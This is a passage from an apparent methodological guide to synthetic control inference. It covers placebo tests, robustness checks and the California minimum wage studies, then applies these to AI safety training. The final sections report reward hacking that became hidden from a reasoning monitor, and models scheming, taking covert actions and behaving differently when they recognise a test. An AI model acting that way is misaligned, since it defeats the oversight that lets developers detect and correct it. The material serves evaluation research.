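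In Hahn and Shi's simulations, the false alarm rate was wrong in designs where a shared influence affected units differently and the weights couldn't cancel it. Neither longer histories nor the true weights helped. A referee objected that synthetic controls could not have tracked the treated unit in those designs, so nobody should have used the method there. Hahn and Shi also tested the raw gap after the event. Ferman and Pinto (2017) report in *Placebo Tests for Synthetic Controls* that the ratio of errors after the event to errors before it does much better.

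Ferman and Pinto still found serious problems with the ratio. They simulated 20 units in ten pairs, with a shared influence for each pair, ten periods after the event and no effect. These are some of the false alarm rates for a 5% test:

| Situation | 5 periods before | 20 periods before | 100 periods before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event coincides with a high shared influence | 12.8% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
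| Treated unit is less noisy than the donors | 13.7% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| The same, with slow-moving shared influences | 24.0% | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Researcher proceeds only if the early fit is very close | 10.1% | 10.3% | 10.5% |

In the first row, the event happens just as the treated pair's shared influence moves to two standard deviations above its average. The ideal synthetic control would be the other member of the pair, but the software also puts weight on units that don't share the influence. False alarms are more common with a longer history. They are also most common when the outcomes have little noise, because a small bias then stands out. So a close match over many periods doesn't prevent false alarms when the event's timing depends on the outcome's shared influences. After 100 periods, the false alarm rate was 41.6%, compared with 14.2% when outcomes also followed long-run trends.

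In the second row, the treated unit's noise has a tenth of the variance of the donors' noise. Dividing by the early error should correct for this, but when the history is short, the weights fit some of the noise, so the early error predicts the later error poorly.

The last row describes common practice. Researchers usually abandon the analysis if the treated unit fits badly, but they keep every placebo, however badly it fits. This selects for treated units with a small denominator in their ratio.

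A graph of placebo gaps can mislead in a similar way if it excludes only the donors that fit worse than the treated unit. The remaining donors that fit better tend to have small later gaps, which makes the treated unit look unusual. Ferman and Pinto suggest dividing each placebo's gaps by its own early RMSPE and multiplying the result by the treated unit's early RMSPE.

### If some units were likelier to be treated

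In *Synthetic Control Method*, Firpo and Possebom show how to check how much the p-value depends on the equal-chances assumption. They give each unit $j$ its own chance $\pi_j$ of being the treated one, so that

$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\pi_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r_j \ge r_1\}.$$

Suppose California was $k$ times as likely to get the law as each of the other 38 states. Its share of the total chance is then $k/(k+38)$. Since no other state had a ratio as high, this share is also the p-value:

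| $k$ | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 1.5 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 7.3% |
| 5 | 11.6% |

The result reaches the 5% threshold at $k = 2$. California was plausibly more than twice as likely to pass a large tobacco tax as Kentucky or North Carolina, which grow tobacco. It is less clear whether the same is true for states such as Colorado. The 2.6% therefore seems fragile as an error rate, although the estimated effect may still be about right.

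Firpo and Possebom's general procedure raises the weight of every unit at least as extreme as the treated one until the result loses significance. They write $k$ as $e^\phi$, so equal chances correspond to $\phi = 0$ and California's limit is $\phi \approx 0.69$. If the original result isn't significant, they lower those weights instead. West Germany ranked first of 17 countries, which gives a p-value of 5.9%. This would fall to 5% if West Germany had been 0.84 times as likely to be treated as each other country. But it is unclear what it would mean for a country such as France to have been slightly more likely than West Germany to reunify.

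### The refined placebo test

Lei and Sudijono's test compares the treated unit with two donors at a time and checks whether the treated unit has the highest ratio of the three. West Germany's 16 donors form 120 pairs, so there are 120 comparisons. In the comparison with Austria and Japan, for example, the other 14 countries supply all three synthetic controls. West Germany does not have the highest ratio in five of the 120 comparisons, which gives a p-value of 0.042, below the ordinary test's 0.059.

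The test limits false alarms because at most one of the 17 countries can get a p-value of 5% or less. To get one, a country can lose at most six of its 120 matches, so two such countries could have at most 12 losses between them. But any two countries meet in 15 matches, one for each possible third country, and at least one of them loses each time, so they have at least 15 losses between them. If each country was equally likely to be treated, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/17, or 5.9%.

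The refined test's actual false alarm rate can be below the theoretical limit because sometimes no country wins enough matches, whereas in the ordinary test some country always ranks first. In the simulations with 30 states, the refined test could reject at the 2% level, which the ordinary test can't do with so few units, and its false alarm rate stayed below 2%. Compared with the shortcut of leaving the treated unit out of the count, the refined test detected large effects more often and medium-sized ones slightly less often. In subsets of 14 countries from the German data, its false alarm rate was much closer to the theoretical limit.

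The refined test doesn't always give a smaller p-value. For the Basque Country, Lei and Sudijono got 0.67 from the refined test and 0.41 from the ordinary one. They kept regions with a poor early fit, which may partly explain both figures.

The test still assumes that every unit was equally likely to be treated. Lei and Sudijono examine how much the result depends on this assumption by letting each unit's chance differ from $1/N$ by a factor of up to $\Gamma$ in either direction, where $N$ is the number of units. California's result can lose significance at $\Gamma = 1.4$, when each state's chance lies between 1.8% and 3.6%. They consider this robust to moderate confounding, which seems generous for a law that voters chose. West Germany's result can lose significance at $\Gamma = 1.1$, so the significance gained by the refined test depends on the countries having almost exactly equal chances.

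### Uncertainty from variation over time

Another approach is to compare the treated unit with itself in other periods. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (Imbens and Viviano, 2023) explains that which comparison makes sense depends on why the event happened. It separates the reasons a particular unit had the event from the reasons the event happened at a particular time. If shared conditions influenced the timing, inference for synthetic control should rely on variation across units. Inference for a forecast from the treated unit's own past should instead rely on variation over time. Synthetic difference-in-differences needs to account for both. The paper's main results are for settings with many treated units, so they are only a rough guide when there is a single treated unit.

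Conformal inference uses variation over time. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu developed it for synthetic control in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls* (2017). The researcher assumes the event had no effect and fits the weights to all periods, including those after the event. If the assumption is right, the gaps after the event should look like the earlier ones.

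Take the invented developer A, whose early rates of harmful help were 33, 29, 27 and 25 and whose later rates were 15.6 and 12.2. Fitting all six quarters puts weights of 0.46 on B, 0.54 on C and zero on D. The gaps are then:

| Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −6.2 |

The absolute values of the last two gaps add up to 11.0, more than for any other of the 15 possible pairs of the six quarters. The p-value is therefore 1/15, or 6.7%, compared with 25% from the placebo test across these four developers.

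This p-value is valid if the gaps are exchangeable over time, which means that without an effect every ordering of them would have been equally likely. It is then valid even if the synthetic control is badly specified or overfits. When gaps persist from one period to the next, a common alternative keeps them in order and shifts them all through time, wrapping the last ones around to the start. This gives only six arrangements here and a p-value of 17%. In simulations by Chernozhukov and his co-authors, fitting the weights to all periods, including those after the event, gave accurate false alarm rates with only 19 periods before the event. Fitting them only to the periods before the event was less accurate, even with 99 of those periods.

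AI release schedules make exchangeability doubtful. If A released a model only every second quarter, the six quarters would contain three models, and each model would produce two similar gaps. A p-value that accounted for this similarity would be closer to 1/3 than to 1/15.

Permuting periods can also be necessary in an experiment. *Synthetic Design* (2021) describes software that chooses which units to treat so that the comparison will be accurate. This means that units are not equally likely to be treated, so the paper permutes periods instead of units. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) leaves some earlier periods out of the fitting and permutes only those and the periods after the event. This avoids comparing later gaps with early ones that are artificially small because the weights were fitted to them, but it leaves fewer periods for fitting.

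Matias Cattaneo, Yingjie Feng and Rocío Titiunik take a different approach and put a prediction interval around the counterfactual. Let $w_j^*$ be the best weights for prediction and $u_t$ the gap that even they would leave in period $t$. The error in the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau_{1t}-\tau_{1t} = \sum_{j=2}^{J+1}(w_j^*-\hat w_j)Y_{jt} + u_t.$$

The sum is the error from estimating the weights, $u_t$ is a new shock, and the interval allows for both. For example, if the sum lies within ±1.5 points with 95% probability and the shock lies within ±3 points with 95% probability, an interval of ±4.5 points around the estimate contains the true effect at least 90% of the time.

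According to Lei and Sudijono, these intervals assume stationarity and weak dependence. Roughly, shocks must follow the same pattern after the event as before it, and shocks far apart in time must be nearly unrelated. Neither assumption requires every unit to have had the same chance of experiencing the event, so we don't need to ask whether France could have reunified. But if an AI developer changes its whole training process at the event, its shocks may be larger afterwards, which would violate stationarity.

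According to *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026), time-based methods also share a weakness. They either estimate noise from early gaps that the weights were chosen to reduce, or rely on exchangeability to handle dependence over time. Four quarters of nearly perfect fit could therefore produce a narrow interval around a poor counterfactual.

### When trouble prompts the new method

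Developers often adopt a safety method because a problem has just appeared. Part of a bad score may be bad luck, such as an unlucky training run, so the next model would probably score better even without the new method, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a developer's models usually help with 10% of harmful requests, but one release helps with 14% by chance. The developer adopts a new method that has no effect, and the next model returns to 10%. In a before-and-after comparison, the method would appear to have cut the rate by 4 percentage points.

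Synthetic control does better if it doesn't match the bad score. When the donors' rates are flat, the best match is the average of the treated developer's earlier scores. If one of $n$ earlier scores is 4 points too high, the synthetic control is $4/n$ points too high. The useless method then appears to cut the rate by 2 points with two earlier releases and by half a point with eight. *Matching on Noise* (Cummins, Miller and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to study this kind of bias.

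The placebo test across developers is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the placebo event at each donor doesn't follow an unusually bad release. Ferman and Pinto's analysis doesn't cover this case either, because they let the event depend on shared influences but assume that it is unrelated to temporary shocks. Imbens and Viviano assume that the reasons for who is treated are independent of the reasons for when treatment happens, which fails if a developer acts because its own model has just misbehaved.

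The opposite error is also possible. If new training data caused the bad score, the rate might have stayed at 14% without the method. A synthetic control at 10% would then show no effect, even though the method cut the rate by 4 points. Retraining the bad release with several seeds would help a developer tell these cases apart. If the other runs score around 10%, the bad score was mostly luck, and the researcher can leave it out of the fitting. If they all score around 14%, the problem probably would have persisted.

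An outsider can't retrain the model, but could look for times when a donor had a similarly bad release and didn't adopt the method. Those donors probably tried other repairs, so the comparison would estimate how much better the method works than the usual repairs, which may be more useful to know.

Differences in volatility can also make the placebo result misleading. A cautious developer may change its training gradually while its rivals overhaul theirs with every release. Ferman and Pinto's simulations suggest that a 5% test could then give a false alarm 14% to 24% of the time with five periods before the event, and few developers have many more releases than that. If a cautious developer ranks first in the placebo test, the result is therefore weaker evidence of an effect than its p-value suggests.

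It may be unclear what it would mean for another developer to adopt the same training method. For example, a method might train a model on the developer's own written principles and past incidents, which a rival doesn't share. We can still measure the rival's gap when it made no such change, which is all that Abadie's benchmark requires. But we can't assign the rival a meaningful chance of having adopted the method. Even where we can, the chances are probably unequal across developers. With ten donors, a developer that ranks first has a p-value of 9% if all eleven developers were equally likely to adopt the method, and 23% if it was three times as likely as each rival.

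### Three sets of placebos

An evaluator can look for placebos in other developers, in the same developer's earlier releases or in sibling training runs. Each choice assumes a different lottery:

| Placebos | Assumed lottery | Smallest p-value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 other developers | Each developer was equally likely to adopt the method | 9% | Developers differ in volatility and in their interest in safety |
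| 4 earlier releases | The method was equally likely to arrive with any of the five releases | 20% | A recent problem may have determined the timing |
| 19 sibling runs | Each run was equally likely to get the method | 5% | The effect may differ in a full-scale model |

Other developers are often the only placebos available to an outsider. They show how far a developer can drift from its synthetic control over the same months, including drift caused by any shocks to the industry.

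Earlier releases from the same developer are more alike in volatility. Each also included new data and other changes, so their gaps show how much an ordinary release moves the safety score. This helps check for the bundle problem, because a release with the new method should stand out from releases with only the usual changes. But if earlier releases also included successful safety improvements, their gaps will be large and the test may miss a real effect. Lei and Sudijono note that such a test is exact if the event was equally likely to occur at any time within a chosen window, but that the window is usually short.

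A developer could actually run this lottery by randomly choosing which of its next five releases gets the method. It would have to accept a delay in using a method it expects to make its models safer. That may be reasonable for a minor refinement, but probably not after a serious incident.

Random assignment is much easier with sibling runs. The developer prepares 20 runs, picks one at random for the new method and gives the others a different seed or a harmless change. If the new method has no effect beyond that of the placebo change, the chosen run has a one in 20 chance of ranking first. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, even if some runs are more volatile than others, because each run was equally likely to be chosen.

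Runs that differ only in their random seed are a poor placebo if the method adds training. The placebo runs should then get the same amount of extra training on material unrelated to safety. That training may itself change behaviour, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where documents about baking also reduced misbehaviour. A comparison with such placebos measures only what the method's content adds, so the developer would also need some runs with no extra training to measure the method's whole effect.

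When a developer can randomise, treating only one run wastes most of the information. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one treated run with the average of 19 others has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Treating half of the 20 runs reduces the standard error to 0.9 points. With only six runs, there are 20 ways to choose which three to treat, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 5%, the same as with one treated run among 20.

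## Test the result with false dates, dropped donors and other specifications

The p-value from a placebo test across units depends on the treated unit having been chosen at random, which is rarely the case. Researchers can also test an estimate without assuming random choice. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as the date of the event or the list of donors, and check whether the result is as expected.

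### Move the event to a false date

In a placebo test in time, or backdating, the researcher assigns the event a false, earlier date when nothing happened. They compute the weights using only data from before the false date, then compare the treated unit with its synthetic control between the false date and the real one. Unless people reacted to the event in advance, any gap between the two during that time is a prediction error.

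Abadie repeats the analysis as if German reunification had happened in 1980 instead of 1990. The new synthetic control still follows West Germany's GDP per head closely from 1981 to 1990, although those years had no influence on the weights. A gap then opens around 1990, in the same direction as the original estimate and somewhat smaller. This timing is good evidence for the study because the calculation didn't use the true date of reunification. If the synthetic control tended to drift from West Germany after a few years, the gap would probably have opened earlier.

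We can run the same test on the invented developer A by pretending that its safety method arrived after the second quarter. Weights of about 0.39 on B, 0.09 on C and 0.52 on D match A's first two quarters exactly:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.0 | 29.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Synthetic A | 33.0 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| Gap | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.8 | 1.3 | −8.0 | −8.4 |

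The typical gap in the third and fourth quarters is 1.5 points, compared with an RMSPE of 0.6 when all four early quarters determined the weights. The 1.5-point gap is a more realistic measure of prediction error, and it is still far smaller than the gaps of about 8 points after the real date. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida include this kind of out-of-sample check among their seven principles for synthetic control studies.

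The false-date test fails if a large gap opens before the real date. Either the synthetic control is a poor match or the event took effect early. For example, a developer might have added part of a new safety method to a minor update three months before announcing it. The developer can check its own records for this. An outsider who suspects early adoption can use the earlier date in the main analysis too, so that those three months don't influence the weights.

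Passing the test is weaker evidence when only a few periods lie between the two dates. Suppose A had been improving by an extra point every quarter since the third, for reasons unrelated to the method. That drift would produce gaps of −1 and −2 before the event, which we couldn't distinguish from noise, and −3 and −4 after it. More than 40% of the estimated effect would be drift.

Backdating also leaves less data for fitting the weights. If a developer has eight quarters of pre-event scores and moves the event back by four, only four remain, so the test may fail just because the history is too short. Backdating also can't detect a change that arrived together with the event, such as new training data in the same release. A researcher who tries several false dates should report all of them.

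### Drop one donor at a time

A leave-one-out test drops each donor with a positive weight in turn and recomputes the weights of the remaining donors. Donors with zero weight don't need testing, because removing one changes nothing as long as the importance of each predictor stays fixed.

Abadie dropped each of the five countries in synthetic West Germany in turn. Every version tracked West Germany closely before 1990 and showed a loss afterwards, and the estimates were centred on the original one. So the sign of the effect doesn't depend on any one country. The size is less certain, since removing Austria raised Di Stefano and Mellace's estimate of the loss by about half.

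For developer A, the test gives:

| Donor removed | RMSPE before the event | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | −7.7 |
| B | 3.5 | −6.1 |
| C | 1.5 | −8.4 |
| D | 0.9 | −7.5 |

Removing B changes the estimate most, from −7.7 to −6.1, but it also leaves a poor fit, because C's and D's rates are mostly too low to match A's. The change therefore gives little reason to doubt the original estimate.

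A large change in the estimate after removing a donor is more worrying if the fit barely changes. Abadie suggests checking whether that donor had another intervention or a large shock of its own after the event. Suppose D loosened its safeguards after the fourth quarter, which raised its later rates by 10 points. The average effect would then be −9.9 with the full donor pool and still −7.5 without D, while removing D would raise the RMSPE only from 0.6 to 0.9. The researcher should find out what happened at D before deciding whether to keep it.

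Leave-one-out can't detect a problem that all the donors share. If every rival copied A's method and got half the benefit, the estimates would all agree at about half the true effect. Two donors can also share a problem that the others don't have, for example because both trained on outputs from the same model. If the researcher removes only one, the software may move that donor's weight to the other, so it is better to remove both together.

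### Check outcomes the event should not affect

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from \$16 to \$20 an hour. In *The Effects of California's \$20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) compared prices in four Californian metropolitan areas with prices in 17 others. By December 2024, the price of food away from home had risen 3.3% to 3.6% more in California than in the comparison areas. They ran the same comparison on goods and services that the law didn't affect, including food at home, and found no extra increase.

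This makes general inflation in California an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out a cost increase that affected only Californian restaurants, such as higher rents for restaurant space, because that would also have raised restaurant prices without raising grocery prices.

A researcher can also compare groups that the event should affect to different degrees. The wage law applies only to chains with at least 60 US locations, and Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's \$20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, finds that the law raised wages mainly at large employers. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, wages rose 1.1% to 2.4% at the smallest firms and 10.4% to 11.8% at firms with 500 or more employees. A general rise in Californian pay would probably have reached both groups.

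For a safety training method, the unaffected outcome could be a score on arithmetic problems. Suppose a synthetic control study finds that a release cut harmful help by 8 points and raised the arithmetic score by 6, while the placebo gaps in arithmetic rarely exceed 2. Safety training is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the release probably included something else, such as better data or a larger model. That change may also have caused some of the 8-point drop in harmful help. We can't find out how much by subtracting 6 from 8, because a larger model may improve arithmetic far more than it improves refusals.

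A fall in the arithmetic score would be harder to interpret, because the safety training may have damaged the model's other skills. The fall would then be a real side effect.

A useful outcome for this check is one that the safety method should not affect but the suspected bundled changes would. Simple arithmetic is useless if every developer's models already score 99%, since a better model could hardly score higher. An arithmetic test also wouldn't detect a stricter filter on dangerous requests introduced in the same release. Checking more outcomes raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is about 40% for ten independent outcomes with a 5% false alarm rate each.

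### Try other reasonable specifications

A study can pass all these checks and still depend on choices that another researcher would reasonably make differently. For example, economists who made different choices disagree about how California's fast-food wage law affected jobs.

Dube measures the law's effect on employment as an own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in wages. He estimates that the law raised fast-food wages by about 7%. Ordinary difference-in-differences gives an elasticity of −0.19, and synthetic difference-in-differences gives −0.04. Across 32 specifications the elasticity ranges from −0.29 to +0.26, so the estimated effect on employment is positive in some of them.

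*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) finds larger losses. The median estimate in the current version is that employment fell by about 3.5% after two years. Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) puts the wage increase in the team's earlier work at roughly 8%. Dividing the employment change by that wage increase gives an elasticity of about −0.44, which is outside Dube's range.

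Both studies use the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). A brief on the first version of the Clemens study, *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment*, also shows the effect of adjusting for other Californian industries. Each row of this table changes one choice:

| Choice | Study | Estimated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
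| Estimator | Dube, QCEW | −1.4% with difference-in-differences, −0.3% with synthetic difference-in-differences |
| Data set | Clemens and colleagues, after one year | −3% with the QCEW, −1.5% with the QWI |
| Length of study | Clemens and colleagues, QWI | −1.5% after one year, about −3.5% after two |
| Other industries | First version of the Clemens study | −3.2% without the adjustment, −3.6% with it |

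Changing the estimator, the data set or the length of the study shifts the estimate by one to two percentage points, which is a lot when the estimates range from roughly zero to −3.5%.

The two sides also correct for earlier trends in ways that move the estimate in opposite directions. According to the brief, fast-food employment grew slightly faster in California than in the rest of the country in the two years before the law's enactment. Clemens and his co-authors adjust for this, which makes the estimated loss larger. The adjustment is right if California's fast-food employment would have kept growing faster without the law. But those two years came during the recovery from the pandemic, and California may have been catching up after a deeper slump.

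Dube instead uses data from 2015 onwards to reweight other states so that they match California's employment before the law, and he estimates a smaller loss. He argues that such methods suit a single treated state because its peculiarities can't average out across other treated states. His donor pool contains only the 20 states where the federal minimum of \$7.25 applies to fast-food workers. This avoids donors that were raising their own minimum wages, but it also excludes states such as New York and Washington. Altiorem reports that Idaho gets 61% of the weight and Utah 22%, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether California's fast-food jobs would have followed the same course as theirs without the law.

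Dube attributes part of the difference between the data sets to lower turnover after the law. The QCEW counts everyone paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so when one worker replaces another within that period, it counts two people for one job. Altiorem reports that the share of workers leaving their jobs each quarter fell by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points. A quarter has six or seven two-week pay periods, so this drop could have reduced the QCEW count by about 0.5% to 0.9% with no loss of jobs.

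That would explain between a third and 60% of the difference that Clemens and colleagues find between the data sets after one year. It doesn't explain why they find the same decline in both data sets after two years, unless turnover had returned to normal by then. Dube's QWI data end in 2024, nine months after the law took effect, so they would not show a later decline.

The disagreement over how to handle earlier trends seems the hardest of these to settle. A placebo test in time might help, because both sides could apply their adjustments at several false dates and see which better predicted California's employment.

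Jonathan Meer, a co-author of the Clemens study, defended its first version in Our Weekly's *Newsom's office challenges report on \$20 fast food wage increase* (2025). He said the paper starts with the raw data, shows every adjustment and takes its headline figure of 18,000 lost jobs from the median estimate. Using the median prevents researchers from picking the estimate they like best, but the median still depends on which specifications they include. Suppose three specifications give estimates of −0.3%, −1.4% and −3.2%, so the median is −1.4%. If the researchers add two slight variants of the last specification, with estimates of −3.1% and −3.3%, the median becomes −3.1%.

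A much longer list doesn't remove this problem. *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the same law on a very large scale and also discusses Dube's results. Its synthetic controls are all for one state over the same short period, so they are far from 1,000 independent tests. They are more useful for finding out which choices change the estimate.

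Three donor pools, three sets of predictors, two graders, two scales and three study lengths give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 specifications. An AI evaluator can run them all and report the average estimate for each option. If the average is −3.1 points with one grader and −0.4 with the other, and no other choice changes it by more than half a point, the conclusion depends on the grader. If 100 of the 108 estimates are negative, this doesn't mean that the method being tested has a 93% chance of working, because another change made at the same time could have made nearly all of them negative.

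The researcher can also discard specifications that predict badly. In *Pooling Multiple Case Studies using Synthetic Controls*, Dube and Zipperer (2016) choose among sets of predictors by how well each set predicts the donors' outcomes. Because the donors were not treated, a researcher can do this without looking at the treated unit's result. If several specifications predict about equally well, as they often will, the researcher should report them all, even if the published plan names one as the main analysis.

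### Test the method where the answer is known

A researcher can see how far off an observational method is by applying it to a case where a randomised experiment has already measured the effect. Economists have made such comparisons since the 1980s, mostly with small surveys, and the observational estimates often differed from the experimental ones.

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, repeat the exercise for job training programmes, using tax records that cover 327 million American adults. They train a machine learning model on people who hadn't enrolled in a programme, then use it to predict what each participant would have earned without one, based on work history, demographics and neighbourhood. A second model predicts who enrols, and they combine the two to estimate each programme's effect. They compare their estimates with the results of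 37 randomised trials.

The typical error of these estimates was comparable to that of the trials themselves, and 60% smaller than that of the simpler statistical models in earlier work. The estimates may still be biased, because more motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to earn more, and tax records don't measure motivation. Chetty and colleagues therefore use the trials to estimate how much the bias varies between programmes, and include that variation in the uncertainty when they evaluate a programme that has had no trial.

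These results don't show that synthetic control is accurate, because Chetty and colleagues used a different method and had hundreds of millions of people for comparison, while a study of AI developers may have ten rivals. AI developers could still copy the procedure, using their finished ablations as the experiments.

The developer hides the ablation's control run and builds a synthetic control for the treated run from other sibling runs that split off some time before the treatment began. Let $Y_1$ be the treated run's final score, $Y_c$ the hidden control's and $\hat Y$ the synthetic control's. The difference between the two estimates of the effect is

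$$(Y_1-\hat Y)-(Y_1-Y_c)=Y_c-\hat Y.$$

The treated run's outcome is in both estimates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is the synthetic control's error in predicting the outcome without the treatment. Suppose the treated model helps with 6% of harmful requests and the hidden control with 9%, so the ablation's estimate is −3 percentage points. If the synthetic control predicts 10.2%, its estimate is −4.2 points and its error is −1.2 points. This error is measured on a run with the same recipe as the treated run apart from the treatment, whereas a placebo test across units measures errors on donors, which may be easier or harder to predict than the treated run.

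One ablation shows little about the typical error, so the developer should repeat the exercise. Suppose that over 12 past ablations the errors average −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The developer then studies a new method without a control run and gets a synthetic control estimate of −3 points. If the new error comes from the same roughly normal distribution as the old ones, a 95% interval for the effect is

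$$-3-(-0.5)\pm 2.2\times 1.6\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx -2.5\pm 3.7,$$

or −6.2 to +1.2 points. The factor of 2.2 allows for having only 12 errors to learn from. The interval includes zero, so this developer couldn't rule out that the method had no effect. Part of the spread is random variation between the hidden control runs, which makes the interval somewhat too wide. Averaging several control runs for each ablation would reduce this.

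Whoever builds the synthetic controls shouldn't know the ablations' results, or the errors may look smaller than they will be in a new study. A developer that uses some ablations to improve the procedure should test the final version on others. It also shouldn't leave out ablations with disappointing results.

The measured errors apply only to similar studies. Sibling runs share a developer, a grader and much of their data, so errors from small sibling runs probably understate the errors in a comparison with rival developers. To measure the errors in that comparison, a developer would need to compare a full-scale model trained without the new method to a synthetic control made from its rivals' models.

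## Apply the method to a new training method

Google and OpenAI have each published figures on how a change in training altered a model's behaviour. Neither company built a synthetic control, and in both cases sibling runs would measure the effect of the change better than a synthetic control. Both cases still show which data a synthetic control study of a training method would need and how much of it is missing.

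### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model takes a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly, it may mention the shortcut in its reasoning, which helps the developer notice. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning itself. They use this run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

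The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Three measures changed over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
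| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure is misleading by itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and the 26% rise means it took 126 on the same number of tasks at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A synthetic control study that counted hacking-related terms could fit well and rank first in the placebo test, yet still lead a developer to keep a harmful penalty.

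In such a study, the treated unit would be the training run, the periods would be its checkpoints, and the donors would be similar small runs without the penalty. If the penalty applied from the first step, there would be no useful history for choosing the donor weights, because the only earlier score would be the starting model's, which all the runs share. Rivals' released models would be poor donors for a small experimental run.

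The main rival explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning caused these changes. As training goes on, a model may find more shortcuts or change how it writes its reasoning, even without a penalty. Google could check this against a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning, so the penalty presumably could no longer act on it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, according to Cheng's quotation. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the 61% fall. The other two changes need the same comparison before anyone attributes them to the penalty.

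One sibling can't show how much such runs vary by chance. But the run was small, so Google could probably train six more and apply the penalty to three chosen at random.

Nobody introduced the accidental penalty in response to a bad score, so regression to the mean is less of a worry than it would be with a deliberate change. It could still matter if Google chose this run for analysis because its reasoning already looked odd.

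Developers can also use training variants to test which stage of training matters. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes applying Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had only been through pretraining. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, though the researchers don't extend this finding to other model families. If a safer Gemini release has both a new reinforcement learning method and new fine-tuning data, the data may well explain more of the improvement.

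### OpenAI's anti-scheming training

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI describes how it worked with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research to try to reduce scheming. As a proxy, they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

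They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of written principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and tell the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it can't comply. To check that the training carried over to new situations, different researchers independently built the tests, which comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI also used an internal test based on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use:

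| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, while deception in conversations fell by a little over half. OpenAI warns that the reductions aren't directly comparable because the two kinds of test use different methods. It also doesn't fully understand why deception in conversations didn't fall further. Rare but serious failures remained.

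OpenAI suggests that recognising tests may explain part of the difference. The trained models recognised tests more often, and scheming increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added such thoughts. The researchers could only do this because they could read the models' reasoning, and they worry about future models whose reasoning they can't read.

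The treated units here are the trained versions of o3 and o4-mini. Since OpenAI could run the original and trained versions on the same tests, progress elsewhere in the industry can't explain the difference between them. A synthetic control would have added little, because its main benefit would have been to remove the effect of that shared progress.

The remaining possibility is that almost any extra training would have changed the results. OpenAI also saw test recognition rise during ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities. Training a sibling of o3 for the same extra amount on unrelated tasks would measure this effect. If, hypothetically, that sibling's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 9%, extra training in general would account for 4 points of the 12.6-point drop, and the anti-scheming content would account for the other 8.6. Some of those 8.6 points could still reflect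 better test recognition, which is why the results from realistic conversations are useful.

Other developers provide few donors. OpenAI and Apollo also found problematic behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but with two donors the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, and each model has only one score, while the method needs a series of scores over time. OpenAI mentions a pilot in which developers evaluate each other's models, including with these scheming tests. If the developers repeated the tests on every main release and on archived models, outsiders could eventually have the series they need.

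The published results also suggest measuring the outcome in log-odds when studying this kind of training. In percentage points, o3 improved 50% more than o4-mini (12.6 against 8.4), but in log-odds the improvements were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two models from one developer.

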